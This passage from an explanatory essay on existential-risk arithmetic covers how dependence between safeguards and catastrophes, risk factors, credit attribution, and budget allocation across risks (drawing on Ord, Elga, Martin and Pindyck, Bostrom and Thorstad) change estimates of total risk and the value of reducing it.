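The same article also warns against treating prevention and recovery as independent, since the same institutions may be responsible for both. If a government's collapse allows a catastrophe to begin, that government will not be there to organise the recovery. An estimate that multiplies the probabilities of the two failures therefore needs the probability that recovery fails given that prevention has failed.

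Records of past failures provide more direct evidence. If the safeguards in Y were independent, the second and third would both fail in 1% of the cases where the first did. At the point where Y ranks equally with X, they would both fail in about 17% of those cases. If the shared cause were that large, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing 17 failures of the first safeguard without a triple failure, so such a record would be good evidence against it. At a 10% failure rate, it takes about 170 trials to collect 17 failures. Engineers can test a valve that often, but nobody can run 170 trials of a worldwide ban on dangerous research. Even a long record may mislead if it doesn't cover the extraordinary conditions in which the catastrophe would happen.

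Physical separation does not rule out dependence in an assessor's estimates, because the safeguards may all rely on one doubtful assumption. Suppose each safeguard has a 1% chance of failing if the assumption is true and a 91% chance if it is false, and the assumption has a 10% chance of being false. Each safeguard considered alone still fails 10% of the time:

One safeguard fails: 90% × 1% + 10% × 91% = 10%  
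All three fail: 90% × (1%)³ + 10% × (91%)³ = 7.5%

Scenario Y would then have a probability of 4.5%, even though no fire, war or faulty software connects the failures. This is the hidden factor from the three-step example, and inspecting the equipment might never reveal it. Assessors can test for it by asking what they would conclude if the first safeguard failed. If the answer is "we must have misunderstood the problem", the other two failure rates should rise sharply.

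### When one failure makes the next less likely

Dependence can also be negative, meaning that one failure makes another less likely. Rausand gives the example of two machines that heat or shake each other. When one breaks down and stops, the other has better conditions.

People can produce the same effect by learning from a failure. If the first safeguard in Y failed visibly and early enough, governments might spend heavily on the other two. Suppose this reduced the second safeguard's failure rate to 4%, and a second failure then prompted a still stronger response that reduced the third's to 2%:

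P(Y) = 60% × 10% × 4% × 2% = 0.005%

That is about a twelfth of the figure under independence. X still ranks above Y, but a third scenario with a probability of 0.03% would move from below Y to above it.

An early failure may prompt people to make later failures less likely, but it can also be a sign that the problem is harder than they thought. In the three-step example, the hidden factor raised the scenario's probability from 12.5% to 36.5%. Suppose that the first step alarms people enough to halve the chance of each later step, whether the problem is hard or easy. The steps' probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, become 50%, 41% and 44.5%. The scenario's probability drops to 9.1%, which is lower than the 12.5% calculated by ignoring both effects. If the response cut the chance of each later step by only a tenth, the scenario's probability would be 29.6%.

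Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether people would heed a smaller AI disaster, and part of that dispute is about how much one failure would reduce the chance of later ones. People also need time to respond, so this negative dependence is more plausible when failures are years apart than when all the safeguards face the same crisis in one week.

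## When one catastrophe changes the probability of another

Whole scenarios can depend on one another, just as the steps and safeguards inside them can. A world war might speed up research on biological weapons, and a severe pandemic might weaken the governments that guard nuclear weapons. Such links affect the total risk and can change which catastrophe is most worth preventing.

### Why Ord's total is 1 in 6

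Ord's total of 16.7% is lower than the 19.0% obtained by adding his eleven figures. It is also lower than 17.8%, the total after removing double counting on the assumption that the risks are independent. AI contributes 10 percentage points to the sum, engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks from human activity together contribute 6.7, and other risks from human activity contribute 2. The remaining seven risks contribute about 0.3 in total.

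The gap between 17.8% and 16.7% may be just rounding, since 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. It could also reflect dependence between the risks. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on the book, Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", which would lower the total.

The Fréchet bounds put Ord's total between 10% and 19%, so a mistake about dependence can't change it by more than a factor of about two. The same mistake can change the value of removing a particular risk by much more.

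### A check for dependence

The same notes describe a robustness check from *The Precipice*. The assessor first assumes that the risks are independent, then that they are fully correlated, then that they are fully anti-correlated, and sees how much the answer changes. Suppose, for illustration, that one risk is 10% and another is 5%:

| How the risks are related | Total risk | Fall if the 5% risk is removed | Fall if the 10% risk is removed |
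|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14.5% | 4.5 points | 9.5 points |
| The smaller occurs only along with the larger | 10% | 0 points | 5 points |
| They never occur together | 15% | 5 points | 10 points |

Each fall equals the risk's own probability minus the probability that both catastrophes occur. Because the amount subtracted is the same for both risks, the fall for the larger risk is five percentage points greater in every row, and dependence cannot reverse their order.

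When there are three risks, dependence between two of them can change which risk is more useful to remove. Suppose the risks have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 4%. If all three are independent, removing the 5% risk lowers the probability of at least one catastrophe by 4.3 percentage points, and removing the 4% risk lowers it by 3.4. But if the 5% risk occurs only along with the 10% one, and the 4% risk is independent of both, removing the 5% risk doesn't lower that probability at all, while removing the 4% risk lowers it by 3.6 points.

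When risks are small, dependence between them can lower the total much more than it can raise it. In this example, moving from independence to complete exclusion raises the total by half a percentage point, while moving to full correlation lowers it by 4.5 points. An assessor who is short of time should therefore look for reasons why the catastrophes might happen together.

The check also assumes that removing one risk leaves the other as likely as before. In the middle row, this assumption would be right if both catastrophes came from a third condition, such as a breakdown of international order. If the larger catastrophe causes the smaller, preventing the larger prevents both, and the total falls by 10 points instead of 5. The correlation is the same in both cases, so the assessor also has to know what causes what.

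### Which catastrophe comes first

Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 90% chance of destroying humanity in the next ten years. If humanity survives, AI has a 90% chance of destroying it in the ten years after that:

Pandemic: 90%  
AI: 10% × 90% = 9%  
Total: 99%

The pandemic looks ten times as dangerous as the other danger only because it comes first. Removing either danger would lower the total risk from 99% to 90%. In 81% of futures both would be fatal, so people would have to prevent both to survive.

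The order also affects what a forecast means. A forecaster should put the chance that AI destroys humanity in the second decade at 9%, or at 90% when assuming that humanity survives the first decade. Someone who mistook the 9% for the conditional figure would calculate a total risk of 90.9% (1 − 10% × 91%) instead of 99%.

With the probabilities Ord lists, the order in which catastrophes occur matters little. If his estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics are independent, coming second lowers the probability of either one by only a third of a percentage point. The earlier danger may still deserve attention first, since people can work on the later one afterwards.

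### Risk factors and compound risks

Some conditions are dangerous mainly because they make other catastrophes more likely. Ord calls these existential risk factors, and measures each by how much total existential risk would fall without it. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he estimated that eliminating any chance of war between great powers would reduce existential risk over the next century by about a tenth. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times the 0.1% chance he gives of nuclear war directly causing an existential catastrophe.

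This puts risk factors and direct risks in the same units. Ord noticed that people who worry about existential risk tend to admire work on asteroids more than work on US-China relations, although the asteroid risk is far smaller.

A compound existential risk arises from two or more distinct events, none of which has to be an existential risk by itself. The entry *Compound existential risk* in an online reference work illustrates this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert, and the congestion stopped controllers from keeping taxiing planes off the runway. Similarly, climate change might raise international tensions and so set off an AI race.

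How much a risk factor matters depends largely on the size of the risks it affects. Ord sketched two ways in which climate change might do harm indirectly. In one, there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, which makes natural pandemics ten times as dangerous. In the other, the ordinary strain of climate change on governments makes the biggest risks a tenth larger. With his figures of 0.01% for natural pandemics and 10% for AI:

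Natural pandemics: 5% × (0.1% − 0.01%) = 0.0045 points  
AI: 10% − 10% / 1.1 = 0.91 points

The dramatic effect on a tiny risk adds about 1/200 as much as the modest effect on a large one. Ord's rough guess for climate change as a risk factor was between 0.1% and 1%. He said researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk considered it a much bigger danger than he did, largely because of indirect effects.

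He also called the concept dangerous. Education, prosperity and peace probably all reduce existential risk somewhat, so almost anyone can use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Millions of people may also already influence a large risk factor, leaving any one group little to add.

Two critiques argue that the field still handles such links badly. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that *The Precipice* and similar work treat the risks as nearly independent, which makes it seem sensible to ask which one is biggest. *A critique of The Precipice* describes one person who favours work on AI because an AI catastrophe is the most probable and could strike without warning, and another who favours work on nuclear war because it could come sooner and is also a risk factor, and finds no clear way to settle their argument. Ord's measure settles part of it, since both people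 can estimate how far the total risk would fall without their chosen danger. The measure doesn't determine how much weight to give to how soon or how suddenly a danger could strike.

### A war followed by a larger danger

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major war. If it happens, there is a 1% chance that it ends humanity's prospects directly. Later in the century comes a second danger, perhaps from AI, which has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe after peace and 13% after a war that humanity survives:

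Peace, then the later catastrophe: 90% × 10% = 9.00%  
War that is itself the catastrophe: 10% × 1% = 0.10%  
War, then the later catastrophe: 10% × 99% × 13% = 1.29%  
Total: 10.39%

Without the war, the total risk would be 10%, so preventing the war lowers the risk by 0.39 percentage points, nearly four times its direct share. The rise in the later risk accounts for 0.30 of those points. The other 0.09 is the war's direct risk minus one tenth, because in a tenth of those cases the later catastrophe would have happened anyway.

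This can change the ranking. Suppose a physics experiment has a 0.2% chance of destroying the world and is unconnected to anything else. Its direct risk is twice that of the war, but cancelling it would lower the total risk by only about 0.18 percentage points, less than half as much as preventing the war would.

The result depends on the effect of the war on the later danger, which is the hardest number to estimate:

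| Later risk after a war | Total risk | Fall if the war is prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9.99% | −0.01 points |
| 10% | 10.09% | 0.09 points |
| 11% | 10.19% | 0.19 points |
| 13% | 10.39% | 0.39 points |
| 20% | 11.08% | 1.08 points |

The war contributes more existential risk than the experiment once it adds about one percentage point to the later risk. In the top row, the war reduces the later risk, for instance by destroying the factories that make AI chips. A one-point reduction is enough to cancel the war's entire direct risk, so preventing the war would leave existential risk almost unchanged, though it would still save a great many lives. If the destruction only delayed the dangerous technology, much of the apparent reduction would disappear over a longer period.

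The calculation so far also leaves out the fear of war. Countries that expect to fight may build weapons and refuse to cooperate even if no war comes. Suppose the later risk would be 9% in a world with no threat of war, and the threat alone raises it to 10%. Removing the threat would then reduce the total risk by 1.39 percentage points, from 10.39% to 9%. Most of the benefit comes from futures in which the war would never have happened. Ord's estimate of 1.7 points is for removing the chance of war altogether, and he mentions better cooperation and fewer new weapons as reasons.

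### Crediting the shared part

If a war makes an AI catastrophe more likely and the catastrophe then happens, preventing either one might have saved humanity. An assessor who attributes the whole loss to each of them counts it twice.

Public health has the same difficulty. Dattani and Roser (2023) explain in *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* that the deaths caused by smoking, air pollution and obesity can't simply be added up. A smoker in a polluted city might have survived either with cleaner air or without cigarettes, in which case the death counts toward both totals. Wiener (2020) points out in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* that the joint effect of several hazards can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Analysts had worked out ways to divide a joint effect among its causes by the 1980s.

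One way is to remove the dangers in sequence and credit each with the fall that follows. For the war and the later danger, in percentage points:

| Method | War | Later danger | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each by itself | 0.39 | 10.29 | 10.67 |
| Remove the war first | 0.39 | 10.00 | 10.39 |
| Remove the later danger first | 0.10 | 10.29 | 10.39 |
| Average of the two sequences | 0.24 | 10.14 | 10.39 |

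The sums use unrounded figures. The first method gives 0.29 points too much credit in total. Removing the dangers one at a time gives the right total in any order, but it gives more credit to whichever danger is removed first. Averaging over every possible order avoids this bias, and economists call the result the Shapley value.

The right figure depends on the decision. A government that can prevent the war but can do nothing about the later danger should use 0.39. If it is confident that others will eliminate the later danger, it should use 0.10. The average is useful for a chart whose parts must add up to the whole, but it is the wrong figure for either of these decisions. If a programme tackles both dangers, the assessor can calculate the total with and without the programme and does not need to divide the credit between them.

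Removing each risk separately can also give the risks too little credit in total. In the earlier example of two 90% risks, removing either one alone lowers the total risk by nine points, so together they are credited with only 18 of the 99 points. Averaging over the two orders of removal credits each risk with 49.5 points. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the effects of risk factors likewise need not add up to the whole, because eliminating one changes what eliminating the next will achieve.

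### Double catastrophes

*Double catastrophe*, a 2013 paper by Seth Baum and two colleagues, describes a compound risk. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a few years, so governments would have to keep replacing them. If a pandemic or nuclear war caused society to collapse, the spraying would stop and temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without it. The survivors of the first disaster would then face a second when they were least able to cope. Baum and his colleagues thought the worst plausible outcomes included human extinction.

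Whether to start spraying therefore depends partly on how likely a collapse is. Suppose that spraying would lower the direct existential risk from climate change by 0.08 percentage points. Suppose also that a collapse has a 5% chance of happening, and that sudden warming would raise the chance of never recovering from it from 10% to 13%:

Added risk: 5% × 3% = 0.15 points  
Net effect of spraying: 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07 points more risk

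If the chance of collapse were 2%, the added risk would be 0.06 points, and spraying would make humanity slightly safer. Wiener calls such choices catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs, because a precaution against one disaster can increase the danger from another.

Ord is sceptical that double catastrophes add much to the total risk. Two unrelated events that each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening, and he found it hard to think of realistic numbers that made the combination important. He said he would welcome attempts to prove him wrong. Wiblin wondered whether such stories seem likely for the same reason that people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Ord thought this might be so, but warned that it is too easy to dismiss an argument by naming a bias.

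The arithmetic is right for unrelated events, but in Baum's scenario the collapse causes the spraying to stop. Once a programme is running, the chance of both events is close to the chance of a collapse alone. Ord's scepticism is more convincing today, before any programme exists. If there is a 20% chance that governments will ever depend on spraying, the added risk falls from 0.15 points to 0.03.

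Two catastrophes together can never be more likely than either one alone, but the combination can still be a greater existential risk than the first alone. In the war example, the war has a 10% chance of happening, and there is only a 1.29% chance that it happens, humanity survives it, and a later catastrophe follows. Yet that 1.29% is about 13 times the chance that the war itself is an existential catastrophe. Much of that 1.29% risk would exist without the war, so preventing the war removes only the part that the war adds. If the chance of the later catastrophe were 0.01% after peace and 0.013% after war, the war would add only 0.0003 percentage points to it, and an assessor could safely ignore that effect.

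## Comparing the value of reducing one risk while others remain

The largest risk is not always the best one to spend money on, because people may be able to do very little about it. On Ord's figures, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. Suppose, with invented effects, that a given budget could cut the AI risk by a fiftieth or the pandemic risk by a fifth:

AI: 10% to 9.8%, a fall of 0.2 percentage points  
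Engineered pandemics: 3.33% to 2.67%, a fall of 0.67 points

The money would achieve over three times as much against pandemics. The size of a risk only sets an upper limit on how much anyone can gain by reducing it.

These are falls in individual risks, and humanity might escape a pandemic only to die of something else. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them rises by less:

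Gain in survival = fall in one risk × P(surviving all the others)

The last factor depends on the background risk, the remaining existential risk from all other sources. If AI and pandemics were the only dangers, the gain would be 0.19 points for the AI programme (0.2 × 96.7%) and 0.60 points for the pandemic programme (0.67 × 90%). The formula needs adjusting when risks are correlated, and it treats every catastrophe as a total loss.

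### A small risk followed by a large one

Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of destroying humanity and there is no other danger. Eliminating the risk raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, a gain of one percentage point. Now suppose that AI will have a 99% chance of destroying humanity ten years later, if anyone is still alive:

With the pandemic risk: 99% × 1% = 0.99%  
Without it: 100% × 1% = 1.00%

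The same programme now raises the chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points, because AI destroys humanity anyway in 99% of the futures in which the programme prevents a fatal pandemic. People in those futures would still have ten more years of life, a benefit not included in the chance of survival. If the larger danger came centuries later, the time in between could be worth a great deal.

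Cutting the AI risk from 99% to 98% would raise the chance of survival from 0.99% to 1.98%. This gain is 99 times the gain from eliminating the pandemic risk, although each programme reduces one risk by one percentage point.

The AI risk does not affect how the pandemic compares with other small risks. If a supervolcano had a 0.5% chance of destroying humanity, eliminating the pandemic risk would still be about twice as valuable as eliminating the volcanic one, because the 99% AI risk divides both gains by 100. But the AI risk does affect how eliminating either one compares with work whose benefits arrive sooner, such as relieving poverty.

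### Dividing a budget

Elga and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. Each risk has a baseline chance of survival, s, and a responsiveness, a, which is how far that chance would rise if the whole budget went to that risk. They assume that half the budget buys half the rise. If v is the share of the budget that a risk receives, then:

P(survival) = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

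Spending a little more on one risk raises the chance of surviving it in proportion to a, which raises the overall chance of survival in proportion to a/s. The next dollar should therefore go to the risk with the highest a/s, or equivalently the lowest s/a. Elga and colleagues call s/a the "complacency" of a risk. Complacency is low when money is effective against the risk or when humanity is unlikely to survive it.

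The second reason is less intuitive. They give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%:

Raise the lower chance by 5 points: 9% × 40% = 3.6%  
Raise the higher chance by 40 points: 4% × 80% = 3.2%

To find the best division, they rank the risks from lowest complacency to highest and fund the first k of them:

Share of a funded risk = 1/k + (average complacency of the funded risks − its own complacency)

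The right k is the largest number for which every funded risk gets a positive share. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of surviving risk A and a 70% chance of surviving risk B. The whole budget would add 30 points to the first chance or 28 points to the second:

Complacency of A: 60 / 30 = 2.0  
Complacency of B: 70 / 28 = 2.5  
Average: 2.25  
Share for A: 1/2 + (2.25 − 2.0) = 75%  
Share for B: 1/2 + (2.25 − 2.5) = 25%

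Spending the money a little at a time gives the same answer. A has the lower complacency, so it gets the first half of the budget, which raises its survival chance to 75% and its complacency to 2.5. The two risks then have equal complacency, so they split the other half equally.

| Share for A | Share for B | Survive A | Survive B | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | Nothing spent | 60% | 70% | 42.0% |
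| 75% | 25% | 82.5% | 77% | 63.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 84% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 70% | 63.0% |
| 0% | 100% | 60% | 98% | 58.8% |

An even split falls only half a percentage point short of the best allocation here, but the gap can be much larger. If the baseline chances of surviving the two risks were 5% and 90%, and the whole budget could add 40 points to the first or 5 to the second, all of the money should go to the first. Humanity would then have a 40.5% chance of surviving both risks, compared with 23.1% under an even split.

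Elga and colleagues acknowledge that returns are rarely proportional to spending in practice. The first million dollars usually pays for the most promising projects, so later millions achieve less. These diminishing returns favour spreading money more widely than their formula implies, although the formula can be modified to account for them.

### How people divided $100 million

Elga and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,072 US participants in total, to test whether people can work out the best way to divide a budget among risks on their own. Each participant played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk and divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. The goal was to minimise the chance that any of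 the three happened. Each participant solved six of the 120 versions of the problem.

The 783 participants in the first experiment spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, and the participants' allocations averaged 1.03. Averaging across people may exaggerate the difference. If half the participants gave everything to one risk and half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split between those two risks, even though no participant split the money.

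People gave more money to the risks that money could reduce most, but they gave too little weight to the baseline chance of survival. The researchers fitted a simple formula with one weight for baseline survival and another for responsiveness to funding. The weights that best fit participants' allocations were 0.97 for baseline survival and 2.39 for responsiveness, while those that best fit the ideal allocations were 3.63 and 2.98. People therefore gave responsiveness about 80% of its ideal weight and baseline survival only about 27%.

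The mistake might have come from the problem's wording, so the second experiment tried two alternatives. One group of 797 people saw the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances that it would happen. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each survival chance. For risks A and B above, those factors would be 1.5 (60% to 90%) and 1.4 (70% to 98%), which puts the risks in the right order of priority without further calculation.

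Neither wording helped. Average allocations correlated at 0.83 and 0.90 with those in the first experiment, and the weight on baseline survival was even lower, at 0.34 and 0.40. Elga and colleagues also report that mean allocations did not differ between the wordings, but they could not have differed, because three shares of one budget always average a third. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of the group given them failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about 34% of the others.

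Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of separate projects. Someone choosing between 63.5%, 63.0% and 58.8% in the table above would then not need to know about complacency. The suggestion seems sensible, but they did not test it, and they note that policymakers might perform differently from the general public.

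### Grilo's objection

When Elga summarised the study on an online forum, the commenter Vasco Grilo objected that the effect hardly matters at realistic levels of risk. The summary illustrated the task using disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave humanity less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. Grilo thinks humanity is almost certain to avoid extinction in the near term. In that case, a planner can ignore the baselines and fund whichever project cuts a single risk by the most percentage points per dollar. Grilo argued that this works well enough as long as no risk is above 10%.

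Elga mostly agreed, and calculated how large the effect is for two risks. Raising the first survival chance by a small amount x adds x × s₂ to overall survival, and raising the second by x adds x × s₁. The first improvement is therefore better by a factor of s₂/s₁:

Survival chances of 90% and 99%: 99 / 90 = 1.10, or 10% more  
Survival chances of 80% and 99%: 99 / 80 = 1.24, or 24% more

Elga called the difference modest when survival chances are above 90%.

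No risk on Ord's list is above 10%, so reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth at most 11% more than reducing any other risk by the same amount. This difference is trivial when the estimates themselves could be wrong by a factor of three. But for someone who accepts Soares's 77% estimate for AI risk, reducing that risk is worth 4.3 times as much as an equal absolute reduction in a 0.1% risk. An assessor can therefore use Grilo's shortcut to rank projects unless one of the risks is large.

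The shortcut is less reliable for estimating how much a project achieves. If humanity faced ten independent risks of 10% each, reducing one of them by one percentage point would raise overall survival by 0.39 points, whereas the shortcut gives a gain of a full point. The gain is smaller because humanity would have only a 39% chance of surviving the other nine risks.

### Catastrophes that are expensive to prevent

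Elga's model assumes a fixed budget, but a society also has to decide how much to spend. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) study this choice for disasters such as pandemics, terrorism and climate change. They find that a society should sometimes choose not to prevent a catastrophe even though preventing it, considered alone, would be worth the cost.

They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by the largest share of consumption that people would give up, now and for ever, to be rid of it. The cost is the share they would actually have to give up. In one example there are three catastrophes, one large and two smaller:

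| | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large catastrophe | 50% of consumption | 33.3% |
| Each smaller catastrophe | 37.5% | 20% |

Every benefit exceeds its cost, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend averting all three. But each payment leaves people poorer, which makes the next one hurt more. Martin and Pindyck allow for this by converting the percentages into changes in welfare. In this example, a share x of consumption becomes 1/(1 − x) − 1. The large catastrophe then has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and each smaller one has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. In these units benefits add and costs multiply, so the best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of:

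V = (1 + sum of the benefits) / product of (1 + each cost)

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption given up | V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 20% | 1.28 |
| Large only | 33% | 1.33 |
| All three | 57% | 1.37 |
| Large and one smaller | 47% | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 36% | 1.41 |

The best plan is to avert the two smaller catastrophes and accept the large one. A government that decided one step at a time would instead start with the large catastrophe, because that is the best one to avert alone, then add a smaller one and stop at 1.39.

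Choosing by the ratio of benefit to cost works in this example, since the smaller catastrophes have the better ratios, although Martin and Pindyck conclude from it that this rule fails too. The rule does fail in another of their examples, where one catastrophe has a benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.4 in welfare units, and a second has a benefit of 36 and a cost of 4. The first has the better ratio (20 compared with 9), but averting only the second gives a V of 7.4, while averting only the first gives 6.4. The only method that always works is to compare every combination of catastrophes to avert, and seven catastrophes have 128 combinations.

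### What the three-catastrophe result assumes

The result depends on how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor. Economists measure this by relative risk aversion, which is 2 in the example. At 2, an extra euro is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. If it were 1, each catastrophe could be judged alone, and society should avert all three. Martin and Pindyck regard values from 2 to 5 as normal in economics.

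The costs also have to add up to a large share of the economy. If every cost and benefit in the example were a tenth as large, averting all three would be best. Many small projects can still add up to enough. If averting each of a large number of catastrophes has a benefit of 2% of consumption and a cost of 1.5%, a society with a risk aversion of 2 should avert only about 17 of them. A charity with $100 million is far too small for this to matter, but it might matter for a worldwide ban on a valuable technology.

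Martin and Pindyck apply their method to seven real dangers, using numbers they describe as speculative. At a risk aversion of 2, society should avert a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. At a risk aversion of 4, it should avert the virus, nuclear terrorism, floods and the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In both cases, the benefit of averting each of the seven dangers exceeds its cost.

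### Repeated losses and extinction

The catastrophes in this model reduce consumption by some fraction and can happen repeatedly. Two that each halve consumption leave people with a quarter of what they had. After extinction, nobody is left to suffer a second loss, so background risk has the opposite effect.

Martin and Pindyck show the effect for recurring losses with two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a later date, each halving consumption. If people faced only one, they would give up 33% of their consumption to avert it. If the other will also happen, they would give up 40%, because the other loss will leave them poorer and less able to bear this one. A second extinction risk instead makes removing the first less valuable, as when the 99% AI risk reduced the gain from preventing the pandemic from one percentage point to 0.01 points.

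In Martin and Pindyck's model, preventing one catastrophe weakens the case for preventing the next, because people have less left to lose and have already paid once. If the danger is extinction, preventing one strengthens the case for preventing the next. For example, once the 99% AI risk is gone, eliminating the pandemic risk raises the chance of survival by a full percentage point.

In a working-paper version, also called *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2014) consider a catastrophe that can happen only once. Their example is an event that occurs every 50 years on average and destroys a quarter of consumption. People would give up 25% of consumption to avert it if it could recur, and 14.3% if it could not. Even the one-off event is very different from extinction, because it leaves survivors who go on consuming.

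The model also cannot represent extinction as a 100% loss of consumption. When risk aversion is above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so even a one in a billion chance of losing everything would count as infinitely bad. Martin and Pindyck avoid the problem by assuming that extreme losses are rare enough to keep expected welfare finite.

In a later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) add deaths to their analysis and estimate that people would give up more than 10% of consumption to avert future pandemics. They value lives by what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, and warn that this does not show what a society would pay to avoid certain death. The pandemics they model also recur and leave survivors, so the estimate is a poor guide to the value of preventing extinction.

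The same paper describes a "dead anyway" effect, which complicates the example of the 1% and 99% risks. Someone who will probably die soon has little reason to save money, so they will pay more for a given rise in their chance of survival. Eliminating the pandemic risk raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100% without the AI risk, and from 0.99% to 1% with it. Both are relative increases of about 1%, so people who cared only about money they could spend after both dangers had passed would pay the same in either case, even though the second gain is 100 times smaller. A charity choosing between pandemic prevention and poverty relief should not reason this way, because the money could help poor people before either catastrophe happened.

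## Risk over many centuries and the value of survival

Preventing a pandemic achieves little if AI is almost certain to destroy humanity ten years later. Dangers in later centuries also reduce the value of avoiding extinction now, so that value depends on how long humanity would survive afterward.

### Bostrom's hundred million lives

One of the best-known estimates of that value comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and could support at least a billion people throughout. If each person lives for 100 years, the number of future lives is:

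1 billion people × 1 billion years / 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ = 100 million lives

The arithmetic is correct, and 10¹⁶ lives is the most cautious of Bostrom's estimates. Another, which includes minds running on computers across the accessible universe, is 10⁵² lives. But all 10¹⁶ lives will be lived only if humanity survives for the whole billion years, and the calculation leaves out the chance that it won't.

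### Thorstad's three charges

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that calculations of this kind use cumulative risk where they should use period risk, ignore background risk and neglect population dynamics.

Period risk is the risk in one century, and cumulative risk is the total over many centuries. If the period risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to be at least 10⁻⁸, r can be no more than about 1.8 in a million, though Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the current century is about 90,000 times the 1.8 in a million limit.

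Bostrom's "millionth of a percentage point" could therefore be a cut in the cumulative risk over a billion years or in this century's risk. Cutting the cumulative risk by that much could save 100 million lives, but starting from a risk like Ord's, people would have to make every century about 90,000 times safer, and nobody alive today has that much control over later generations. The same cut in this century's risk is much more achievable, but humanity would still have to survive all the later centuries.

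Those later dangers are part of the background risk. To show how much it matters, Thorstad reworks a study of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%, and assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on for a million years. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a constant risk of extinction from all causes:

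| | Total risk 20% a century | Total risk 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| The spending cuts biological risk in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| The spending cuts it in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The top right figure matches the original by coincidence. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life, so in three of the four cases biosecurity goes from costing less than those charities per year of life to costing at least 18 times as much.

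The charge about population dynamics is that Earth may never hold as many people as it could support. Birth rates are falling, and many demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Thorstad cites a projection in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without an extinction. Cutting extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save at most 300 lives in expectation, instead of 100 million. Thorstad accepts that such long-range projections could be wrong.

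### The Simple Model

A short calculation shows how later risk affects the value of survival. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls it the Simple Model and credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction.

If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this century, has a chance of 1 − r of getting v for the next, and so on:

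Value of surviving this century = v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v / r

At a risk of 1 in 6, survival is worth 6v, or six centuries' value. An action that lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount D makes survival more likely by D, so it is worth:

D × v / r

A relative cut by a fraction f lowers the risk from r to (1 − f) × r. The absolute fall is f × r, so the cut is worth:

f × r × v / r = f × v

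The risk has cancelled out. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk:

20% to 10%: 10% × 5v = 0.5v  
2% to 1%: 1% × 50v = 0.5v

In this model, even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v. A higher risk in every century makes a relative cut no more valuable and an absolute cut less valuable. For example, a cut of one percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% but 0.05v when it is 20%. People who believe that existential risk is very high, however, often take the high risk as a reason to give it priority.

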